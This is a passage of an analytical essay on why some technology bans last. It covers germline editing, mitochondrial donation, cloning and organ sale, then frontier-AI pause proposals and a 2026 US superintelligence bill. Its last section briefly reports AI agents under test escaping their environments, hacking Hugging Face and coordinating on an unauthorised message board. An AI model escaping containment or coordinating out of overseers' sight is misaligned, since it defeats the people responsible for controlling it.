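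Opponents objected to the plan from both sides. Kerry Lynn Macintosh, an American law professor, argued against a moratorium, partly because a temporary restriction can become permanent. The American pauses on fetal research and on federal funding for IVF research support her argument, but each depended on a committee that ceased to exist, and a pause with a fixed end date is harder to prolong by neglect.

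The American paediatrician Jeffrey Botkin had the opposite worry. In *Time to Ban Heritable Genome Editing*, he objected that a moratorium implies the practice will become acceptable once scientists meet certain conditions, and he wanted a ban instead. He argued that proving embryo editing safe might take hundreds or thousands of women as egg donors, while the benefit would go to the few couples whom embryo testing cannot help. He also expected clinics to sell "designer" children whether or not the method worked. These reasons are mostly about harms and benefits, and a large fall in the risk would weaken them.

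Robert Lechler, then president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, agreed that clinical use should remain prohibited but called the word "moratorium" unhelpful (Academy of Medical Sciences' *President's reaction*). Governments did not adopt the proposed moratorium, and many already had stricter rules.

In 2020, Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher who had signed the 2019 call, and three colleagues looked for such rules in the laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) reproduces their figures on laboratory research, which 23 countries prohibited and 11 explicitly permitted. Most had no specific policy.

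The survey found much wider agreement against using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Seventy-five countries prohibited it, although five of them, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates, allowed for exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. But a prohibition in a guideline may carry no penalty, and the survey left out almost half the world's countries. Someone is most likely to try starting such a pregnancy in a country that the survey missed or that had no policy.

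The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which Baylis also signed, argues that governments adopted these prohibitions to protect human rights and children and to prevent a new eugenics. That describes the European convention well, but it fits less well with Germany's ban, which relied on the danger of experiments, or with the American rider, which Congress passed without a separate debate.

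### The exception for mitochondria

After a long public argument, Britain allowed one inheritable change to children's genetic makeup, through mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria contain only 37 genes, compared with roughly 20,000 in the nucleus, but mutations in them can cause fatal diseases. Mitochondrial donation, which researchers first proposed in 1995, gives a child healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, and a girl born this way can pass them to her own children.

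In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit mitochondrial donation through regulations. In February 2015 the Commons approved regulations doing so by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. The government acknowledged that the technique would change the germline, but denied that it was "genetic modification", a term it reserved for changes to the DNA in the nucleus.

Critics thought ministers had picked the definition to suit the conclusion. They had a point, because the phrase "genetic modification" frightened people and the government had good reason to avoid it. But the definition also marked a real difference. Replacing mitochondria does not rewrite any gene, and the combination of nuclear and mitochondrial DNA could in principle have arisen by chance, as *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* observes. The regulations permit only two methods of moving nuclear DNA between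 eggs or embryos, and the fertility regulator must approve each patient.

In the United States, by contrast, the budget rider kept mitochondrial donation out of clinics, even though an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found it acceptable in 2016. The committee set the condition that clinics at first transfer only male embryos, because men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. Also in 2016, the New York doctor John Zhang announced that a boy had been born after he created embryos in the United States and shipped them to Mexico for transfer. In 2017 the FDA, citing the rider, warned him not to market the procedure.

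In July 2025 doctors and scientists in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies to seven women who had used mitochondrial donation under the British rules. All eight were developing normally. Some had inherited faulty mitochondria from their mothers, up to 16 per cent in blood tests at birth, which is well below the level that usually causes disease. The children are too few and too young to establish the long-term effects, but the results are far better documented than anything He has released.

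Australia's law against cloning also made heritable changes to the genome a crime, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. In March 2022 Parliament followed Britain by exempting licensed mitochondrial donation under Maeve's Law, named after a girl with a mitochondrial disease. The law limited donation at first to research and a clinical trial. The first licence, issued in 2025, covered laboratory research and training and did not allow pregnancies.

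Opponents had predicted that the exception would lead to edited babies. In the eleven years since the British vote, neither country has permitted an edit to nuclear DNA in an embryo meant for pregnancy. This is good evidence that legislators can make a narrow exception without soon abandoning the wider rule. However, both countries made their exceptions when editing nuclear DNA was too dangerous to be a serious alternative.

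### Companies enter the field

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two partner organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of patients who might benefit while other therapies were improving, and the lack of ethical agreement. By the organisations' own estimate, the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade, so a ten-year pause would probably end too early.

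These groups represent scientists and companies that edit patients' body cells. They have good scientific reasons for caution, but they also have an interest in distancing their work from embryo editing, since a scandal over a child harmed by it could frighten patients and regulators away from both. Their support for a pause is consistent with Herzog and Parson's finding that practitioners often back moratoria that may head off stricter rules.

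That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Genomics, a company to edit human embryos. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company campaigned to revise the budget rider but closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow its laws. According to Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, it aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks.

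Other companies may not wait for American law to change. Preventive, co-founded by Harrington and backed by the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong, has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates, according to Undark. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials. In November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call for a moratorium in response to the commercial plans.

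Some enthusiasts for embryo editing are mainly interested in enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide reading "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He argued that embryo testing already helps nearly all couples at risk of passing on a serious disease, so parents would want editing for taller or cleverer children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who opposes embryo editing, also expects demand to come from parents seeking enhancement. If they are right, the medical argument for embryo editing applies to very few of the people who would pay for it.

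The science has improved too. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome. In 2026 the team tried base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter instead of cutting both strands. Zimmer reported in June that the researchers changed two genes, one affecting cholesterol and the other a form of haemoglobin, and found none of the extensive damage they had seen before, though some embryos were still mosaics.

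Egli acknowledges in his paper that clinical use "remains premature", according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He thinks scientists might change three to five genes in one embryo, but hundreds or thousands of genes influence intelligence. Editing is therefore unlikely to make a child much more intelligent, but a clinic could still sell it to parents for that purpose.

Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos and makes predictions about their height and intelligence, will pay for the next stage of Egli's work because the federal government does not fund research on human embryos. The company has a commercial interest in the results, and it advertised on the New York subway under the slogan "have your best baby". As with IVF in the 1980s, the funding bar has not prevented the research.

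South Africa's position is unclear. Its national guidelines on research ethics, revised in 2024, set out conditions for research on heritable editing, including strict oversight and long-term monitoring. Baylis and others read them as opening the way to edited children. The National Health Act forbids manipulating the genetic material of embryos for reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers editing. Nobody is known to have used the guidelines to attempt a pregnancy.

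### Is the prohibition holding?

The prohibition on germline editing has held so far. Three children have been born from edited embryos, all in one experiment. In response, China imprisoned the experiment's leader and adopted a tougher law. No country is known to have clearly legalised the practice.

But agreement on the principle has weakened. The US national academies in 2017 and the Nuffield Council in 2018 both concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable under certain conditions. Many scientists who support the prohibition now defend it as a pause. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler argued for "at least a temporary moratorium" on edited children in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, but he opposes a ban on laboratory work like Egli's. As the technique improves, the safety argument weakens,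 and the law relies more on objections about eugenics and common heritage.

Public opinion would probably not protect the prohibition in every case. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, most people in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. Yet majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Answers that depend so heavily on the question suggest that most people's views are unsettled and that the case of an actual baby could change them.

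Private contracts are another barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a newer method called prime editing, prohibits licensees from using either method to modify the human germline. Hurlbut credits the American rider with having "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should be permanent, though he thinks those discussions have a long way to go.

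The birth of a gene-edited child in a country with weak rules now seems more likely than legal approval in the United States, where a company would need Congress to drop the rider and then years of evidence to satisfy the FDA. He Jiankui's experiment was easy to condemn because the twins had no disease to cure. Editing that gave a healthy child to parents who both had sickle cell disease would be much harder to condemn, and other couples would have a reason to campaign for the same treatment.

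## What separated lasting bans from objections that faded

If two parents with sickle cell disease had a healthy child from an edited embryo, many people would expect the prohibition on germline editing to collapse, as opposition to IVF did after Louise Brown's birth, while others would expect it to survive, as the prohibition on cloning has. These precedents don't help much unless we know why the two cases turned out differently.

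### Ten practices side by side

The table divides the six technologies into ten practices, because legislators have often allowed one use of a technique and forbidden another. The safety column describes what people knew when they had to decide. The entries for mitochondrial donation and the 14-day limit describe Britain.

| Practice | In use before any law? | Visible beneficiaries? | Acceptable substitute? | Safety at the time | Tied to an existing political conflict? | Practitioners in favour? | Clear line? | Legal default | Outcome |
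| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childbirth anaesthesia | Yes, and no ban followed | Yes, mothers | No | Uncertain | No | Divided, then yes | No | Legal | Accepted |
| Smallpox inoculation | Yes, for over a century | Few by 1840 | Yes, vaccination | Could start outbreaks | No | Few by 1840 | Yes | Stays illegal | Lasting ban |
| Vaccination | Yes | Hard to see, because they stayed well | No | Good, with some serious harm | Yes, parents against the state | Yes | Yes | Legal | Accepted, with exemptions |
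| Organ donation | Yes | Yes, recipients | Dialysis for kidneys, nothing for hearts | Good for donors, poor for early heart patients | No | Yes | Disputed for brain death | Legal with consent | Accepted |
| Organ sale | Hardly in the US, yes in India | Yes, patients | Partly, donation | Same surgery as donation, but sellers fared badly | No | Mostly no | Yes, payment | Stays illegal | Lasting ban, with a black market |
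| IVF | Yes | Yes, parents | Not for many couples | Uncertain, then good | Yes, abortion | Yes | Yes, conception outside the body | Legal | Accepted |
| Embryo research past 14 days | No | No | Partly, embryo models | No patient at risk | Yes, abortion | Not at first, many now | Yes, a number | Stays illegal | Lasting ban, under pressure |
| Reproductive cloning | No | No | Yes, IVF and donors | Very poor in animals | Yes, abortion | No | Mostly | Stays illegal where a ban exists | Lasting ban |
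| Mitochondrial donation | No | Yes, affected mothers | Partly, donor eggs | Uncertain | Weakly, abortion | Yes | Yes, the cell nucleus | Illegal until Parliament acted | Legal under licence |
| Germline editing | No | Very few | Yes, for nearly all couples | Poor | Partly, eugenics and abortion | Mostly no, for now | Less clear since mitochondrial donation | Stays illegal, but the US rider needs renewal | Lasting ban in Germany and elsewhere, under pressure |

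Some of these entries are debatable. For example, most doctors doubted childbirth anaesthesia at first, and the rule against organ sale only just counts as largely obeyed.

Practitioners' attitudes best distinguish the five practices that are now legal from the five that were banned. Doctors or scientists came to want all five legal practices, and most did not want the other five when legislators banned them. Whether a practice was in use before any law covered it matches the outcome in eight of the ten cases, as does whether it had visible beneficiaries. The two exceptions for visible beneficiaries are vaccination, which is legal although nobody notices its successes, and organ sale, which is banned even though the people it helps are easy to identify.

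Eight out of ten is a weak result. A column filled in by tossing a coin for each practice would match the outcomes, or their exact opposites, in at least eight rows about 11 per cent of the time. With eight such columns, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one would do this well. The chance that at least one would do so in all ten rows is below 2 per cent.

But practitioners' attitudes could simply reflect how safe a practice is and how many patients want it. Surgeons gave up heart transplants when their patients died, and scientists rejected human cloning partly because cloned animals were dying. Comparing pairs of similar practices helps to check this, because a factor that both practices share cannot by itself explain why the law treats them differently.

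### IVF and cloning

Both IVF and cloning create a child without sex, and both can involve destroying embryos. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* points out that if separating sex from reproduction were wrong, IVF and artificial insemination would be wrong too. The Vatican accepts that conclusion, but most voters do not, so this objection cannot explain why they tolerate IVF and condemn cloning.

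Abortion politics is a more popular explanation for the bans on cloning, but it also surrounded IVF, and in Congress it helped to prevent a cloning ban. According to BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called cloning "one of the most widely outlawed activities on the planet" and blamed abortion politics. In 2001 James Greenwood, a Republican congressman, proposed outlawing reproductive cloning for ten years while letting registered researchers clone embryos. Several Democrats supported the bill, but it never came to a vote. The New Atlantis (2015) quotes the theologian Gilbert Meilaender's objection that such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Langlois notes that for people who believe life begins at fertilisation, research cloning is already reproductive.

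The remaining differences all favour IVF. Doctors had been delivering IVF babies for twelve years when Parliament legislated, whereas many governments banned cloning before anyone had made a cloned human embryo. Unlike cloning, IVF had produced healthy children and grateful parents, and a couple who could not clone themselves could still try IVF.

Safety could explain all of these differences. If most cloned animals had been born healthy, some infertile couples would have asked for cloning and some doctors would have offered it. IVF and cloning differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference decided the outcome.

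### Mitochondrial donation and germline editing

Mitochondrial donation and germline editing are more alike, since both make a change that a child can pass on. While ministers were considering mitochondrial donation, Darnovsky (2013) warned in *A Slippery Slope to Human Germline Modification* that Britain would "unilaterally cross a legal and ethical line". Britain then allowed mitochondrial donation but kept its ban on editing the nucleus.

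The number of patients does not explain this. *Germline Modification and Policymaking* (Cussins and Lowthorp, 2018) reports estimates of several dozen to several score candidates for mitochondrial donation nationwide. The fertility regulator's website had claimed that about one child in 200 is born with a form of mitochondrial disease, but that is roughly the share of people with a mutation in their mitochondria. Only about one person in 5,000 has the disease, and most cases come from genes in the nucleus, which the procedure cannot correct.

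These women had alternatives. A clinic could often test their IVF embryos and transfer one with few faulty mitochondria, or they could use a donated egg or adopt. That such a small group of patients with other options won an exception to a long-standing prohibition is a reason to doubt that low demand will protect the ban on editing.

Public support is a doubtful explanation too. The regulator said in 2013 that it had found "broad support", although most of the 1,800 people who answered its open consultation disagreed with introducing the technique. The regulator replied that the answers did not represent the public because anyone could take part. Open consultations do have this limitation, but Cussins and Lowthorp add that later independent polls found similar reservations, especially among women.

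Safety and a line that ministers could defend are better explanations. Mitochondrial donation moves DNA without rewriting it, so ministers could say that the nuclear genes remained off limits. However, "do not change the germline" had been just as clear a rule, so a clear line helps legislators explain where they have stopped but does not prevent them from moving it.

The United States blocks both practices because the budget rider covers every heritable change to an embryo. Cussins and Lowthorp recount that in the late 1990s a few American fertility clinics used a predecessor of mitochondrial donation, treating infertility by injecting material from a donor's egg, including mitochondria, into the patient's egg. Early use, willing doctors and waiting patients were not enough to exempt mitochondrial donation from the rider. Origin Genomics, the embryo-editing company, now also intends to offer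 mitochondrial donation to American patients, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

The biologist John Loike predicted in Scientific American's *Have the Ethical Questions Surrounding Cloning Changed Since Dolly?* that the world would accept mitochondrial donation once people saw one healthy child spared a disabling disease. He was reasoning from IVF, and wrote that "history's lesson is clear." So far his prediction has not come true in the United States, where the Newcastle births have not led Congress to change the rider, though little time has passed and the babies were born abroad.

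### Organ donation and organ sale

Organ donation and organ sale make the clearest comparison because the operation, the surgical risk and the benefit to the recipient are the same. These factors cannot explain why donation is admired and sale is a crime.

Kidney donors are often relatives of the patient, whereas sellers are usually poor. A working paper by Hild and Schmidhäuser suggests that markets designed to reduce the inequality between buyer and seller may meet less resistance. This fits the survey by Elias and colleagues, in which support for paying donors was lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did. But many participants objected even when the agency paid, so inequality does not fully explain the objection.

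Surgical risk cannot explain surgeons' opposition to paying for kidneys, since they perform the same operation on unpaid donors. Practitioners' attitudes therefore seem to matter in their own right, and a dispute among transplant doctors supports this. American and European transplant societies endorsed kidney exchange between rich and poor countries, in which nobody is paid. According to Roth and Wang, opponents in the transplant establishment, particularly in Spain, still won European rules against it by comparing it to organ trafficking.

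### Exceptions to every rule

Each explanation fails somewhere.

| Rule | Case that breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| Legislators leave a practice alone once people use it | Parliament banned inoculation after more than a century of use |
| Visible beneficiaries get the practice legalised | Patients die waiting for kidneys that nobody may sell |
| A substitute keeps a ban in place | Women could use donor eggs, and Britain still allowed mitochondrial donation |
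| Danger leads to a ban | Most early heart transplant patients died, and surgeons paused without any law |
| A link to abortion politics leads to a ban | IVF clinics discard embryos, and IVF is legal almost everywhere |
| Practitioners get what they want | American doctors still cannot offer mitochondrial donation |
| A clear line holds | Conception outside the body was a clear line, and IVF crossed it |
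| The legal default decides the outcome | The Dickey-Wicker Amendment expires every year, and Congress has always renewed it |

Other practices besides inoculation have lost acceptance. Roth includes indentured servitude, in which people sold years of their labour in advance, among the transactions that became more repugnant over time. Lending money at interest became less repugnant.

The legal default is the hardest explanation to test. A practice that nobody has banned is legal by default, so that part of the column repeats the outcome. The default is more useful for explaining how easily a rule can change, but it does not always do so, since Congress has renewed temporary riders for decades and Parliament has altered a permanent prohibition.

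### Did stronger outrage produce longer bans?

IVF would probably be illegal if the strength of the outrage had decided the matter. When researchers first reported IVF experiments in animals in the 1930s, critics accused scientists of playing God, according to *Use of in vitro fertilization*, and newspapers imagined a land of Amazons that no longer needed men. After Louise Brown's birth, the embryologist John Biggers attended a public hearing in Virginia that he remembered as a "shouting match" between opponents of abortion and supporters of IVF, but the state still got the country's first successful IVF clinic.

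Cloning caused at least as much outrage, and bans followed. Loike recalls that Dolly's creators had expected trouble. Wilmut hired a public relations firm, and the paper announcing Dolly avoided the words "clone" and "cloning". If both techniques provoked strong reactions, the strength of the reaction cannot explain why only one became a crime.

Public disapproval does not reliably predict which practices are banned. Americans have usually disapproved of extramarital affairs about as much as of human cloning, but adultery is not a crime in most states. Paying kidney donors remains illegal, even though Elias and colleagues found that a majority supports it.

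How strongly each side feels does not seem to explain which transactions are banned. Roth and Wang asked people who wanted a transaction to be legal, and people who did not, how strongly they held their views. In Spain, 80 per cent of those who wanted prostitution outlawed felt strongly or very strongly, compared with 68 per cent of those who wanted it legal, yet it is legal there. In Germany, 80 per cent of those who supported international kidney exchange felt strongly or very strongly, compared with 63 per cent of those who opposed it, yet the law essentially forbids it.

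These surveys measured calm reactions to short stories, long after most of the laws were made, so they don't show how angry voters were when legislators acted. Outrage may well determine how quickly legislators pass a law, since Britain passed its cloning Act within three weeks of the court judgment that made it necessary. But whether a law lasts seems to depend on other things.

### Macintosh's comparison of cloning and editing

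In 2024 Kerry Lynn Macintosh, the law professor who opposed a moratorium on germline editing, compared that technology with reproductive cloning to learn what encourages legislators to ban new reproductive technologies. She gave two main reasons why cloning provoked so much legislation.

Macintosh expected embryo editing to arouse less hostility than cloning for two reasons. Cloning is asexual because a clone gets its nuclear genes from one person, whereas an edited embryo still comes from an egg and a sperm. People also wrongly thought of cloning as copying a person, a mistake that doesn't arise with editing.

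The other reason is that scientists wanted to clone human embryos and destroy them for their stem cells, which gave opponents of abortion a reason to fight cloning of every kind. Editing avoided this fight because scientists had learned to make and edit similar stem cells without creating embryos.

Macintosh predicted from this history that legislators would fiercely oppose technologies strongly associated with destroying embryos, and she named two. Pronuclear transfer, a form of mitochondrial donation, takes apart two fertilised eggs to build one. In vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs and sperm from other cells, might let couples create hundreds of embryos and discard nearly all of them after genetic testing.

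She then had to explain why Congress had not banned editing. She argued that this was partly because the budget rider already stopped the FDA from authorising a trial, which made a ban unnecessary. She predicted that if Congress amended the rider to allow applications for correcting serious single-gene diseases, legislators would not respond with a ban. Enhancement would be harder because it raises difficult questions about future generations, and Congress might avoid that debate by leaving the rider alone.

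Her account of the rider is convincing. The brief attempt to drop the rider in 2019 supports it, because the attempt ended without anyone having to write a permanent law. But legislators restored the old rider unchanged, which casts doubt on her prediction that they would tolerate a narrower one. The headline of Stein's (2026) report on Origin Genomics, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, makes the rider sound like a criminal law.

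The mistaken belief that a clone would be a perfect copy explains the fantasies of cloned armies better than it explains the case that cloning's most serious critics made. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* accuses President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which Kass chaired, of assuming that people with the same genes must turn out the same. But the council had written that identity was "shaped ultimately by the interaction of many diverse factors". It worried about how a cloned child would feel.

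Asexual reproduction is difficult to test as a cause because cloning is the only asexual practice in the table. Any other feature unique to cloning, such as the number of animals that died, would fit the evidence equally well.

Macintosh's theory fits the evidence less well outside the United States. Germany banned cloning and germline editing in the same Act in 1990. The Council of Europe prohibited heritable changes in 1997, months before its protocol against cloning. Cussins and Lowthorp cite a 2014 survey in which 29 countries already had explicit bans on modifying the germline. If asexual reproduction and the fight over stem cells had driven the bans, legislators should not have banned germline editing so early.

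Asian governments have also treated cloning and embryo gene editing alike, as China did in its 2021 law. On 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament outlawed putting a gene-edited embryo into the womb of a person or an animal. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Japan's older law against cloning sets the same maximum prison term.

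Her two forecasts have had mixed results so far. The Newcastle team used pronuclear transfer for its eight babies, with Parliament's approval. But Japan's new law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, one of the technologies she thought legislators would target. Jiji Press reports that the law is meant to prevent designer babies, so concern about destroying embryos may have had little to do with it.

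### Do bans last because they cost little?

A simpler theory is that bans last when they forbid something that nobody can do or few people want, because nobody has much reason to fight them. Four of the five lasting bans fit this theory well. Britain's 14-day limit and Germany's bans on cloning and germline editing came more than twenty years before scientists could have broken them. Parents who lost inoculation to the 1840 ban could get free vaccination instead.

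The Collingridge dilemma may explain why early bans meet little resistance, whether or not they are wise. As Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist at Erasmus University Medical Center, described it to Undark, governments have plenty of freedom to control a technology while it is new, but they know too little to control it well. When they know more, people may already depend on it.

Roth contrasts hiring a killer with buying drugs, according to SIEPR's *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, a Stanford University account of his 2026 book. Both carry severe penalties, but contract killings are rare while the drug trade flourishes, because murder victims, unlike drug users, don't want the transaction. Cloning, like the drug trade, has willing parties, but apparently very few.

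Cussins and Lowthorp argue that Britain prohibited germline changes because legislators feared the social, ethical and political consequences, not because the techniques were inadequate. They may be right about the motive without refuting the theory that bans last when people give up little by obeying them. Legislators do not ban everything that is impossible, so a moral objection has to explain why a law against cloning exists at all. But that law may have lasted because people lose little by obeying it.

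If bans last because people give up little by obeying them, they should come under pressure when the practice becomes possible and people start to want it. Recent proposals to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research show this pressure. France may reconsider its own rules when it next updates its bioethics law, which *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses. Artificial embryo models could relieve some of the pressure. According to CiRA, a stem-cell institute at Kyoto University, scientists can now grow these models for longer and rely less on real embryos.

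Pressure to allow embryo editing also grew as the tools improved. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had studied it for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to use it in patients until several companies appeared in 2025. But China and Japan tightened their laws after He Jiankui showed that an edited child was possible. Showing that a technology works can provoke a ban as well as weaken one, at least while few patients would lose anything from the ban.

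There has been less pressure for human cloning than the theory would predict from feasibility alone. Greely pointed out in 2020 that the people most likely to want it, such as couples grieving for a dead child, still existed. He suggested to Live Science that cloning might no longer be a "sexy" subject for scientists, who can now hope to improve a genome instead of copying one.

Demand for embryo editing could grow far beyond the couples who are certain to pass on a disease. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the company Preventive, told Undark that editing might eventually help an older woman who produces only a couple of embryos, some of them with a harmful gene. However, clinics currently have to edit embryos before they can test them, so they would also be editing embryos without the harmful gene.

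Bans on organ sales are the hardest to explain with the theory that bans last when societies give up little by keeping them. Kidney transplants are routine and waiting lists are long, yet almost every country has kept its ban despite the great harm to patients.

The ban on organ sales may last because the patients it harms cannot easily point to what they have lost. A kidney patient cannot name the stranger who would have sold her a kidney, and she may still hope for a donor. An Alabama woman whose clinic cancelled her embryo transfer knew the date of the appointment and whom to blame, and legislators restored her treatment within weeks. This is conjecture, but it would explain why IVF patients defeated restrictions in Alabama and Italy while kidney patients have not defeated the ban on organ sales.

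Other reasons the ban on organ sales has lasted are better documented, including the harm to sellers in Chennai and transplant societies' opposition to payment. Patients with enough money have also been able to buy organs abroad, so some of the people best placed to campaign against the ban may have had less reason to.

The best single explanation for most of the lasting bans, including the one on cloning, is therefore that they required people to give up little. A moral objection can also sustain a ban that requires people to give up a lot if the profession involved shares the objection and a partial substitute exists, though many people may then break the law.

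### How much ten cases can show

The ten rows provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. Five of the practices involve human embryos in a laboratory, and in Britain one regulator oversees the rules on all five. The same campaigners, scientists and politicians also appear in several rows. The coin-toss calculation assumed independent outcomes, so a match by chance is more likely than calculated.

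Hindsight is another problem, because the outcomes were known before anyone chose the columns. It especially affects the "clear line" column. In 1970, conception outside the body would have seemed as clear a boundary as any, but people now describe it as one that was bound to move. Macintosh's predictions are valuable because she named her targets before legislators acted. A better test would be to fill in the same columns now for practices whose legal future is still open, such as making eggs from stem cells, and compare them with the law in twenty years.

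Most of the evidence comes from Britain, the United States and continental Europe. Japan's cloning Act provides a partial check. The English version on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, gives human dignity, safety and public order as the reasons for the Act. The first two also appear in the European protocol. This could be because people in very different societies share these objections, or because Japanese officials had read the European texts.

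The table also leaves out the most common response to a new technology, which is to do nothing. Most countries, for example, have never banned reproductive cloning. Because the table compares only practices that provoked laws, it cannot explain why legislators in those countries did not ban it.

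## Red lines and pauses proposed for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Many governments banned human cloning before anyone could do it, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) already had millions of users when campaigners first asked for a pause in 2023. Campaigners have since gained the support of heads of government and found sponsors for bills in Washington and London, but no government is known to have stopped a company from training a more capable model.

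### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and urged governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk.

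The March 2023 letter argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote gave the examples of human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The comparison with cloning is loose, because most opponents of cloning thought it wrong in itself, while the letter called for a pause to write shared safety rules, after which work could resume. In Herzog and Parson's terms, this was a risk-management pause. AI companies had little need to accept it to avoid stricter rules, because few legislators were threatening to stop them at the time.

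No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not agree to the requested pause. Google said in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Musk founded the AI company xAI the same month he signed the letter.

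### Two appeals in 2025

A red line is a limit on what AI may do, or on what kinds of AI may be built, that its backers want to hold regardless of the benefits. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. They urged governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

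The signatories left governments to choose the red lines and offered examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission. This made the call easy to sign, but it postponed the disagreements about which lines to choose. By early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement on them.

A month later FLI published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories who seldom agree, including Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Mike Mullen,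 formerly the most senior US military officer, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

The proposed prohibition was a moratorium because it would end when two conditions were met, though newspapers called it a ban. The statement did not name anyone to judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, giving campaigners a concrete example of the danger. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban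 Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the number of agents at more than 1,000 and complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on building AI data centres until Congress created federal safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). He went much further on 3 September 2026, when he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two men unveiled the legislation on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

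Sanders and Casar's bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence with no end date, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

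The definition of superintelligence covers two kinds of system. The first shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The press release describes the first kind as systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher bar than matching it. Neither document specifies how broad the range must be.

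Reason magazine published the most detailed criticism in November. The bill's full text also prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said in their announcement that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their description the bill would outlaw products that people already use. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

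This criticism is an accurate reading of the text, but the sponsors may not regard it as an objection, since they believe companies have already built systems they cannot control. Their summary has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so they evidently expect some existing models to need changes. The vagueness is harder to defend, because a company risking dissolution needs to know in advance which models are illegal, and it cannot work that out from the phrase "greatly accelerate."

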